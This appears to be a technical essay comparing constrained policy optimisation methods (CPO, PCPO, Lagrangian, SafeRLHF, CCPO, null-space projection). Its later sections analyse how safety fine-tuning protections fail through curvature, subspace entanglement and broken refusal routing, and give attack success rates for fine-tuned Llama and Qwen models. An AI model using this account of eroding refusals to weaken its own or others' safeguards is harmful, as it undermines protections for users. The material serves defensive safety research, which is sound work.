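Suppose the reward gradient is (3, 4), the cost gradient is (0, 1), and a step can be at most 1 long. Without a cost constraint, the best step is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the reward by 5 and the cost by 0.8.

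Null-space projection sets the second entry of the reward gradient to zero. Scaled to length 1, the resulting step is (1, 0), which raises the reward by 3.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from Achiam and colleagues, chooses the best step that keeps the cost within its limit. With 0.5 left in the budget, it takes the step (0.87, 0.5) and gains about 4.6. If the policy is over budget by 0.5, it takes (0.87, −0.5), which gains only 0.6 but brings the cost back to the limit. The step (1, 0) cannot do that.

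PCPO, introduced by Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first takes the unconstrained step, here (0.6, 0.8), and then moves to the nearest point within the budget. With 0.5 of the budget left, that point is (0.6, 0.5), for a gain of 3.8.

A Lagrangian method charges a price m for each unit of cost and moves along (3, 4 − m). Apart from PCPO, whose final step can be shorter or longer than 1, every method here amounts to a rule for choosing m:

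| Rule | Price m | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.8 |
| Lagrangian, if m is now 2 | 2 | (0.83, 0.55) | 4.7 | 0.55 |
| CPO, 0.5 of budget left | 2.27 | (0.87, 0.5) | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| PCPO, 0.5 of budget left | – | (0.6, 0.5) | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Null-space projection | 4 | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization | 5 | (0.95, −0.32) | 1.6 | −0.32 |
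| CPO, budget overrun by 0.5 | 5.73 | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| PCPO, budget overrun by 0.5 | – | (0.6, −0.5) | −0.2 | −0.5 |

(Ordinary distance stands in here for the measure that CPO and PCPO use to limit a step, the average KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.)

A null-space condition is an equality constraint that holds the cost fixed, so an update can't use spare cost budget or repair an existing violation. It also rules out steps that would lower the cost. For example, if the reward gradient were (3, −4) and the cost gradient (0, 1), the unconstrained unit step (0.6, −0.8) would raise the reward by 5 and cut the cost by 0.8. Null-space projection would instead take the step (1, 0), which raises the reward by only 3 and leaves the cost unchanged.

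NSPO constrains the loss of capability. Niu and colleagues start from a problem that allows a small loss, but the projection never uses that allowance. If a safety update would also improve the model's mathematics through a protected direction, the projection removes that improvement, and if mathematics has already got worse, the projection does nothing to restore it. In return, NSPO never has to measure capability during training, whereas a method that sets a limit on the loss has to keep estimating it from fresh samples.

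These methods derive from J. B. Rosen's gradient projection (1960), a general technique for constrained optimisation. It projects the gradient only against active constraints, meaning those already at their limit, so it can use any spare budget. Null-space projection treats its constraints as always active. Uchibe and Doya applied gradient projection to policy gradients in 2007, but Achiam and colleagues object that Uchibe and Doya's algorithm cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

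### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method alternates between two updates. It trains the policy on the reward advantage minus m times the cost advantage, and then it adjusts the price:

new m = max(0, m + α × (cost − limit))

Here α is a learning rate. This method needs only a small change to PPO or a similar algorithm, and the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty weight.

The drawback is that m takes time to adjust. Suppose m starts at 0, α is 0.1 and the cost is 10 units over its limit. If the cost stays that high, m rises by 1 per update and needs six updates to pass 5.73, the value CPO would have used immediately in the example. By the time the cost returns to its limit, m may be too high, which makes the policy overly cautious until m falls again. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes m as a learned penalty for violation and warns that the two updates can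 oscillate.

For this reason, Lagrangian methods guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint only once training has converged. Achiam and colleagues saw the problem in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. The cost stayed close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked before m had increased enough to prevent it. In simpler tasks, starting m at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

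Fixing the penalty coefficient in advance avoids the oscillation but makes the result very sensitive to the value chosen. With the same robot, a coefficient of 1 produced policies with very high constraint costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

Researchers have borrowed remedies from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms that respond to the current overrun and to how fast it is changing, so m can change before the error builds up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances, though its experiments are all in simulation.

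Another approach learns a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state instead of one for the whole policy. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this can make the oscillation worse. A neural network that predicts the multipliers can spread a high value from a hazard to the safe states around it. The paper adds immediate feedback to compensate for the slow response of the learned multipliers.

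### How SafeRLHF works

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the Lagrangian approach to language models. One model learns to score helpfulness from human preferences, and a second learns to score harm. Training maximises expected helpfulness subject to a safety constraint that keeps expected harm under a limit.

The trainer keeps a moving average of the harm scores and uses it to adjust the multiplier m after each policy update. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) weights helpfulness by 1/(1 + m) and harm by m/(1 + m) in the loss. The two count equally at m = 1, and helpfulness has a weight of 10% at m = 9. Dividing by 1 + m stops the loss from growing as m rises.

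*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, updates the logarithm of m:

ln(new m) = ln(m) + α × m × J

J is the cost objective, which is positive when the policy is over its limit. The logarithm keeps m positive, but it also makes m slow to rise when it is low. With α = 0.1 and J = 2, an m of 1 rises to 1.22, while an m of 0.1 rises only to 0.102, an increase about a hundred times smaller. A policy that has stayed within its limit for a long time, and so has a low m, could remain over the limit for many updates if its behaviour suddenly got worse.

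As in other CMDPs, SafeRLHF's limit applies only to the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several attempts to improve on SafeRLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high probability, and SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, trades helpfulness against harm while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which removes the delay but makes the choice of penalty more important.

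To preserve mathematics and coding ability, SafeRLHF relies on a KL penalty and an added loss, called PTX, for imitating earlier training data. Its constraint does not protect these abilities, which may partly explain why it lost so much capability in the NSPO comparison.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO tries to satisfy the limit at every update, including the early ones. Each update has four steps:

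1. Run the current policy and estimate the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b and the distance to the limit.
2. Approximate the reward and the cost as linear, and the KL divergence as a quadratic function with matrix H.
3. Find the step that gains the most reward while keeping the linear cost estimate within its limit and the divergence below a threshold δ.
4. Shorten the step, if necessary, until estimates from the samples also satisfy the limits.

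CPO's solution is a multiple of H⁻¹(g − m·b), the direction a Lagrangian method would take, with H accounting for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. But CPO solves for m from scratch at each update, so there is no delay in adjusting it.

Sometimes no permitted step can bring the cost within the limit. In the example, if the cost exceeds the limit by 2, a step of length 1 is too short to correct it. CPO then takes the step that reduces the cost fastest, (0, −1), regardless of the reward. The reward falls by 4, and the cost is still 1 over the limit.

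Achiam and colleagues prove that if the current policy satisfies the limit and CPO solves step 3 without the approximations, the new policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of actions changes the expected cost in the worst state. For δ = 0.0001, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 14. That may be more than the whole budget. The bound shows that smaller steps are safer, but it is too loose to certify a policy when consequences extend far into the future.

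In practice, CPO did much better than this. It kept the cost almost exactly at its limit in the simplest tasks. In most of the experiments, the cost also included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, to leave a margin. This almost completely cancelled the effect of the approximation errors, although violations were small even without it.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) presents a different method, C-TRPO, which changes how the distance between policies is measured so that the allowed region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. In theory, this keeps the policy within the safety limit throughout training. In tests, C-TRPO reduced violations without lowering the reward.

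Niu and colleagues argue that methods like CPO require too much computation for language models. The main obstacle is the products with H⁻¹, which CPO approximates with an iterative procedure that needs roughly another pass through the network at each iteration. CPO's original experiments used small policies, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. But a version of CPO based on ordinary distance would need little beyond one extra gradient for each constraint, and OGPSA already computes such gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody seems to have compared this version with NSPO. It would be a natural baseline because it could use the tolerance in NSPO's original problem.

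### Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization

PCPO avoids CPO's separate recovery rule. When the policy exceeds the cost budget by 2, PCPO takes the reward step (0.6, 0.8) and then projects it to (0.6, −2). The new policy meets the linear cost limit immediately and keeps the part of the reward step that doesn't affect the cost.

But (0.6, −2) has a length of 2.09, more than twice the allowed length, and linear estimates of reward and cost are less reliable over that distance. Accordingly, Yang and colleagues prove the same bound on violations as CPO's for a policy that starts within its limit, but a bound that grows with the size of the initial violation for one that starts outside. In this example, the second bound is 2.2 times as large as the first for the same γ and ε.

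(The published projection formula omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the estimated change in cost, although the proof includes it. At γ = 0.99, leaving it out would understate the change a hundredfold, so anyone implementing PCPO should check this.)

In the example, CPO does better on reward than PCPO, whether 0.5 of the budget is left or the budget is overrun by 0.5. But PCPO did better in experiments by Yang and colleagues, who compared the methods on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks, such as controlling traffic lights without leaving any light red for more than seven seconds. On average, PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and earned about 15% more reward. For the same gain in reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on one of the simpler tasks and 15 times fewer on another.

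The faster recovery may explain the advantage. CPO can repair small overruns directly, so Yang and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe its update as infeasible whenever the policy is over its limit. CPO's recovery rule matters when the violation is too large to repair in one step, which is more likely in these tests because they all used a very small δ of 0.0001.

PCPO can project using either Euclidean distance or KL divergence. Euclidean projection satisfied the constraints better, but the reward fluctuated. KL projection gave steadier rewards, but it depends on a good estimate of H, which is hard to get for a large network.

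### Projecting only when gradients conflict

A one-sided method, such as SPF, projects the gradient only if the step would make the protected objective worse. For the reward gradient (3, 4), it gives (1, 0), the same result as null-space projection. For (3, −4), it leaves the gradient unchanged, so the step still reduces the cost.

PCGrad is the general version of this idea. It trains one network on several objectives and removes from each gradient any component that opposes the others. PCRPO applies similar projections to the reward and safety gradients, then weights them equally. In the example, the cost-reducing direction is (0, −1), the projected reward gradient is (3, 0), and the projected safety gradient is (0.48, −0.36). Their sum, (3.48, −0.36), is almost entirely a reward step because the reward gradient was five times as long as the safety gradient before projection.

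*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) corrects this imbalance with Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO). CCPO weights each projected gradient by the length of the other original gradient, divided by the sum of both lengths. Here the weights are 1/6 for reward and 5/6 for safety, so the weighted gradients are (0.5, 0) and (0.4, −0.3), which have equal length. Their sum, (0.9, −0.3), increases the reward and reduces the cost.

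The name refers to the cone formed by all positive combinations of the two projected gradients. Each projected gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient, so following it does not change that objective to first order. Any positive combination therefore improves both objectives. A fixed weight m can also improve both, but in this example only if it lies between 4 and 6.25, and that range changes during training.

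Curvature can still cancel the improvement if the step is too long. Assume the gradient of the reward objective changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the gradient of the risk objective by at most L₂. Hao and colleagues prove that an update improves both objectives if the two gradients conflict without being exactly opposite and the learning rate η satisfies

η < min( 1/(2L₁), 1/(2L₂) )

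In the example, the risk falls by at least 0.3η − 0.45L₂η², which is positive for any η below 0.67/L₂. The condition is stricter, limiting η to 0.5/L₂. This limit doesn't depend on how sharply the gradients conflict, but the improvement shrinks towards zero as they approach exact opposition. Near that point, CCPO follows the safety gradient alone.

The proof requires exact gradients, but training uses estimates from samples. CCPO also has no risk budget, so when the gradients conflict, it always lowers the risk, even if the policy is already well within an acceptable limit. In the example, its gain is therefore 1.6, compared with 4.6 for CPO.

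### What the CCPO experiments show

CCPO also replaces the total cost with a risk score between 0 and 1, which a network predicts for each state. If violations count as 1 and safe states as 0, a certain violation three steps ahead has a risk of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.9. With a graded violation measure, more serious violations add more risk. The score is zero only if the policy will never break a constraint from that state, so it can indicate a possible future violation while the current state is still safe.

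In a simulated emergency-braking task, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 starting states, with a mean cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped safely, but its mean cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier and two other methods failed from at least one state.

The harder tests sent four simulated vehicles and robots to a goal past hazards. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the average return (total reward), over five runs:

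| Task | CCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PCRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9 / 23.7 | 50.2 / 22.4 | 46.5 / 19.3 | 42.8 / 22.0 |
| CarGoal | 0.5 / 28.6 | 46.9 / 12.7 | 48.5 / 25.8 | 11.9 / 24.9 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3 / 25.1 | 4.8 / 25.7 | 3.3 / 21.9 | 16.8 / 8.8 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5 / 13.9 | 26.1 / 17.7 | 17.6 / 3.3 | 6.6 / 15.2 |

CCPO clearly had the fewest violations of these four methods, and its return was lower only on RacecarGoal and, slightly, on DoggoGoal. But the violation rate may be an unfair test of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, because they aim to keep the *average* cost at its limit. If the rate counts episodes that exceed the limit, a policy whose average cost is exactly at the limit could violate it in about half of them. Both methods' rates on PointGoal and CarGoal are close to 50%.

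The experiments also don't show whether the projection or the risk score helps, since CCPO introduced both. Separating their effects would require running PCRPO with the new risk score, or CCPO with an ordinary cost. The risk score alone may not be enough. FRI, an earlier method with a simpler risk score, matched CCPO's low violation rate on PointGoal but had violations in 83.6% of episodes on RacecarGoal. FRI uses a different learning algorithm, though, so this evidence is weak too.

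### Mixing in general data

A developer can also preserve a language model's skills by training on them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer can add general examples to the safety data, and in reinforcement learning, they can add general prompts with their own rewards.

Mixing general data into safety training is a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier, m. The general data contributes a gradient that opposes the loss of capability, and the share of general data determines m. The method has the usual weakness of a fixed multiplier, since too little general data leaves the model's skills unprotected and too much slows the safety training.

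Training on a mixture of safety and general data has advantages over projection. It can restore a skill that has already declined, and it can use safety updates that also improve general skills. It works with any optimiser and covers every parameter. But it needs more training, and in the OGPSA experiments it left the model easier to jailbreak than projection did. Niu and colleagues list the large amounts of general data that earlier methods need as a drawback, but they don't compare NSPO with GRPO on a mixture of safety and general prompts. That comparison may be the most useful one for developers, because most would try the mixture first.

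### Does training need a projection at all?

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues question whether the trade-off is as general as people assume. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. They train for capability and measure safety, which is the reverse of NSPO's problem, so their work is more directly relevant to methods such as SPF and GuardSpace.

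Six models trained this way were tested on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. Their rate of harmful answers was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than before training. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose by 24.8 points.

The average hides a less reassuring pattern. On the largest dataset, I-BeaverTails, with 1,000 prompts, the rates were:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before → after (%) |
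|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6 → 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3 → 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3 → 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9 → 15.7 |

Only the runs that started with a very unsafe model improved. The model that was safest at the start, with 32 billion parameters, gave 58 more harmful answers, an increase of nearly four standard errors. This result is the most relevant for someone who wants to preserve good refusals.

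That model also learned very little. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by three problems, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The models trained by supervised fine-tuning on different data reached 93.2% and 91.6%. They became much more harmful, but they also changed much more, so the experiment doesn't show that the verifiable reward caused the difference in harmfulness.

Cho and colleagues also explain this theoretically. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response pattern by exp(success rate / β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If success and safety are statistically independent, the share of safe responses doesn't change.

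This argument depends entirely on the assumption that a response's safety is independent of its success. Suppose half of the original responses are safe and training triples the weight of successful ones. The safe share stays at 50% if safe and unsafe responses succeed equally often, but it drops to 35% if 20% of the safe responses and 80% of the unsafe ones succeed.

Without independence, the theory still bounds the change in safety, but the bound is weak at the β values used, 0.0001 and 0.001. When β is this small, the best policy gives almost all its probability to successful patterns. If each pattern either always or never succeeds, the bound allows a change of more than 100 percentage points whenever fewer than half of the original responses succeed.

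The theory also treats each prompt separately. Answers to harmful requests earn no reward for correctness, so the best policy answers these requests exactly as before. A real model uses the same weights for harmful requests and mathematics problems, so training on one can change how it answers the other. Null-space methods are designed to prevent this interference, so a proof that leaves it out can't show that they are unnecessary.

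In tests by Wu and colleagues, GRPO without a projection kept general capability as well as NSPO did. A developer can therefore start with ordinary training, test both safety and capability, and add general data or a projection only if one of them declines.

### Matching the method to the problem

The choice usually depends on the type of limit. If a designer can write the limit as a formula and it must hold at every moment, ATACOM is the natural choice. If the limit only has to hold on average, a Lagrangian method is the easiest to build, but CPO or PCPO is worth the extra computation when violations during training do real damage and the policy network is small. CCPO suits a robot whose designer wants to minimise risk rather than keep it within a fixed budget.

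Null-space projection makes most sense when the developer has examples of good behaviour but no reliable way to measure its decline, and the model still behaves well when training starts. A language model with skills worth keeping fits this description. If its skills have already declined, mixing in general data is the better choice.

| Method | What it limits | Known or learned | Budget or equality | If training starts outside the limit | Guarantee | Main cost |
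|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection (NSPO) | Changes in layer outputs | Computed from sample data | Equality | No repair | Exact on sampled tokens if the null space is exact | One decomposition per layer, then a multiplication per step |
| One-sided projection (SPF) | Increases in a protected loss | Estimated from sample data | One-sided, no budget | Keeps helpful steps but doesn't seek them | First-order, for each small step | One extra gradient |
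| Lagrangian methods, SafeRLHF | Average cost | Measured, or learned from preferences | Budget | Gradual repair | Only at convergence | A cost estimate and tuning of the multiplier |
| CPO | Average cost | Estimated from samples | Budget | Repair, without reward learning if far outside | Bounded violation per update | Products with H⁻¹ |
| PCPO | Average cost | Estimated from samples | Budget | Repair, with some reward learning | Bounded violation, looser if it starts outside | Products with H⁻¹ |
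| CCPO | Predicted future risk | Learned | No budget; risk falls in every conflict | Gradual repair | Both objectives improve, given exact gradients and small steps | A risk network and an extra gradient |
| ATACOM | Physical limits in every state | Known, or learned in D-ATACOM | A limit at every moment | Returns from small violations | Stays within known limits, given an accurate model and fast control | A robot model and good sensors |
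| Mixing in general data | Average loss on general tasks | Learned from examples | Fixed weight | Can restore lost skills | None | More data and longer training |

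## How the protection fails, and how to detect it

Projecting the optimiser's final step prevents Adam from moving updates out of the null space. The protection can still fail in other ways, even when every update lies exactly in the chosen subspace.

### Curvature: training that bends into sensitive directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a safe model less safe. This is puzzling if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random update would have about one part in 700 million of its squared length in any given set of 10 directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes this loss of safety to curvature. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the gradient changes as the weights move, and later updates move the weights along those directions.

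The analysis measures safety by the log-probability of ideal responses and assumes that the original model matches the ideal probabilities exactly, though an appendix weakens this assumption. A small weight change Δθ then reduces safety by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Each eigenvalue of F measures how strongly the response probabilities change when the weights move along its eigenvector. The d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace.

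Let S be the projection onto that subspace, g the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The theory has three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d sensitive directions have eigenvalues of at least λ, and all the other eigenvalues add up to at most a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** ‖Sg‖ is at most ε, so the first update almost misses the sensitive subspace.
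- **Curvature coupling.** ‖F^½SHg‖ is at least γ. The vector Hg is the acceleration of the training path, so this condition means that the path bends towards the sensitive subspace.

One theorem gives the price of entering the subspace. The safety loss is at least ½‖F^½SΔθ‖², minus an error that grows with the cube of ‖Δθ‖. The other theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), ‖F^½SΔθ‖ is at least

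½γt² − cεt − an error of order t³

where c is a constant. Squaring the leading term gives the paper's main claim, that safety loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training time would multiply the harm by 16.

An example with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Both weights start at 0, the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and the safety loss is ½b². Gradient flow on the fine-tuning loss moves the weights with velocity (1 + b, a). This is (1, 0) at first, perpendicular to the sensitive direction, but b starts to rise as soon as a is positive. At t = 0.1, b is about 0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.0000125. At t = 0.2, b is about 0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.0002, 16 times as much.

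### Does the argument apply to projected training?

If the trainer deletes the b component of every step, b stays at 0 throughout training. The same holds for any fixed subspace, because a sum of steps perpendicular to it is also perpendicular to it. The drift theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the weights follow the unprojected gradient.

Springer and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that null-space projections protect only temporarily. Their argument applies to a developer who checks once that a task looks unrelated to safety and then trains without a constraint. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the more defensible claim that a projection must be updated as the sensitive subspace moves.

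To see why movement matters, change the safety loss in the example to ½(b − ½a²)². At the starting point the Fisher matrix is the same as before, so a projection computed there still deletes b and leaves a free. But the sensitive direction rotates as a grows, and the projection no longer blocks it. These are the safety losses at t = 0.2:

| Safety loss | No projection | Projection fixed at the start | Projection recomputed continuously |
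|---|---|---|---|
| ½b² | 2×10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 |
| ½(b − ½a²)² | 2×10⁻⁸ | 2×10⁻⁴ | 0 |

In the second row, the fixed projection does far more damage than no projection. The unprojected path happens to curve along with the region where the model stays safe, but the projection straightens the path, so it leaves that region.

That row is also a counterexample to the fourth-power law. All three conditions hold, with γ = 1, but the unprojected safety loss grows as t⁸. The proof omits the error term in the first theorem, which is of order t³ along the path and so exceeds t⁴ when t is small. The law needs a further condition to rule out this kind of cancellation.

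An appendix lets the sensitive subspace rotate. The rotation subtracts ρt² from the bound on drift, so the bound is useful only if γ is more than twice ρ, though the paper requires only that γ exceed ρ. The appendix still assumes unprojected training, so no theorem in the paper covers a projected path with a moving subspace, which is the case that matters most here.

A method's exposure to curvature depends on the condition it imposes on updates. NSPO and GuardSpace constrain a layer's outputs directly, so curvature doesn't affect them if the null space is exact. SPF recomputes its safety gradient at every step, so it is exposed mainly to drift within each step. A design like OGPSA but without refreshing is the most exposed.

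### What the curvature experiments tested

Springer and colleagues ran two experiments, on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the first, they estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. This fits the low-rank condition, but a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Each matrix had 4,096 dimensions, so its eigenvalues would have dropped steeply even if the condition were false.

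In the second, they fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and used another model to score the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, Llama's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 after 100 mathematics problems, 3.70 after 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had picked for their damaging gradients, and 4.51 after 100 openly harmful examples. With low-rank adapters trained on either mathematics or dialogue summaries, Llama scored 1.10, although Springer and colleagues state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

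They also computed an overlap score, the quadratic form of the weight change with the Fisher matrix. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated the more harmful datasets from the benign ones, except for the 100 hand-picked instructions. With adapters, it had no clear relationship to harm. The score can help assess a dataset before deployment, as they propose, but computing it requires the finished weight change, so it can't be used to screen a dataset before training.

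None of these experiments measures γ, tracks harm over training time or uses a projection. The theory plausibly explains why an unconstrained run can drift, but I would not use it to predict how fast.

A developer can recognise a moving subspace by tracking the loss on protected data and the component of the total weight change that lies in the original protected directions. If that component exceeds rounding error, the optimiser or the code is changing the weights in directions that should be protected. If it stays within rounding error but the loss keeps rising, and rises faster as training continues, the sensitive directions have probably moved. With a loss-based method, the developer can then refresh the projection more often or lower the learning rate.

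### Entanglement: directions that serve safety and skill

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no set of directions that held safety separately from the models' other abilities.

The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest singular vectors of the difference in each weight matrix as the candidate safety subspace. For some models, they also built a second candidate by fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers. If either candidate contained only safety, a simple projection could separate harmful from useful learning.

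In their first test, they trained each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics examples and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. The table compares the results for a candidate subspace containing half of the available directions with those for a random subspace of the same size. Harm is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy (%), before → after training | Candidate half | Random half | Harm, before → after training | Candidate half | Random half |
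|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 → 61 | 55 | 53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 72 | 65 | 64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 81 | 76 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 → 36 | 25 | 22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 → 30 | 26 | 25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The candidate half keeps more of the rise in harm than a random half does, and also more of the gain in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply ones where any update has a large effect. That seems right but incomplete. On four of the five models, the candidate half's advantage is larger for harm, so these directions may affect harm more than mathematics. In Llama-2-7B, the candidate half keeps 52% of the rise in harm and the random half keeps 25%, while for the gain in mathematics the shares are 60% and 50%.

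For the second test, they trained on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then removed the candidate subspace from the weight change. Harm fell no faster than mathematical skill. The exact scores are hard to interpret because the table for this test is labelled with the first test's projection, and its scores rise as the listed subspace grows.

The third test measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. For instance, the lines along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.36. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, and the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since one adds safety and the other removes it. The useful and harmful updates might have overlapped so much because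 both started from the aligned model. But a shared starting point doesn't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the useful and safety updates overlapped most.

They also compared the models' internal activations on 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics. The weight-space findings held when they examined individual layers and when they used direct preference optimisation for safety training.

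### How safety can be low-rank and still entangled

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that safety is concentrated in few directions, such as SPF's finding that 10 singular vectors hold most of a safety gradient. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration in the Fisher matrix. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sum of the top 64 was 0.49 for refusals and 0.27 for science questions.

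Even if safety occupies very few directions, the new task may need all of them. Rank counts the directions safety occupies but doesn't measure how much they overlap with the task's directions. For example, a safety gradient of (2, 1) and a task gradient of (4, 2) each have rank one and point the same way.

The studies also analysed different things. SPF and Guo and colleagues analysed gradients at a particular set of weights, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues mainly analysed the total weight change over a whole training run. As with SPF, the similar wording of refusals may explain some of the concentration.

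Ponkshe and colleagues argue that subspace-based defences face fundamental limits. For null-space training, the more direct consequence is that the model may learn new tasks less well. A projection can protect safety even if the protected directions also serve other purposes, but it blocks all changes along them, so a new task that needs those directions suffers. SPF and GuardSpace lost little task accuracy in their experiments, perhaps because they project throughout training, which lets the model learn the task another way. The model can't do this when a subspace is removed from the weight change after training.

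The signs of entanglement are a projected gradient much shorter than the original and a reward that stops improving early. A larger learning rate won't help if the projection has removed the useful part of the gradient. The developer has to protect less, for example by raising the threshold, or switch to a method that allows a small loss.

### Mechanism: a broken route to refusal

Guo and colleagues studied what changes inside a model when harmless fine-tuning weakens its refusals. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and made two safer versions of each by training on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals. They then fine-tuned all six models on general instructions from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. With 100 examples, a batch size of 20 and five passes, each run made only 25 updates. The table gives the ASR in per cent on a set of harmful prompts:

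| Model | Added refusals | Before | 100 Alpaca | 100 Dolly | 100 Alpaca, adapters | 5,000 Alpaca, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 66.9 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 71.0 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 64.5 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 73.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

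An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% before fine-tuning did not guarantee a low ASR afterwards. A fourth Llama model, made safe by direct preference optimisation, went from 0% to 67%. Low-rank adapters helped a lot with 100 examples, but less with 5,000.

Gradients that conflict with safety affect how severe the damage is, but the usual explanation, that a few examples with such gradients cause it, is incomplete. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and safety collapsed with both selections. With the first method, the three Llama models had attack success rates of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. With the second, the rates were 62% to 71%, and the model with 10,000 refusals did worse than it did with random examples.

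This is weaker evidence against projection than it may seem, because Guo and colleagues didn't test a projection. The first method measures similarity to the gradient of a harmful dataset only once, before training, whereas a projection acts on every step. An example can therefore pass the first method's test and still produce a harmful step later.

They attribute this to a failure of routing, meaning that the model still represents a request as harmful but no longer turns that representation into a refusal. When they read off the model's likely next word from its intermediate layers, the signal for refusal was still present after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance had become stronger. Adding 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Without any training, starting each answer with an apology cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9%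 on one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% on another.

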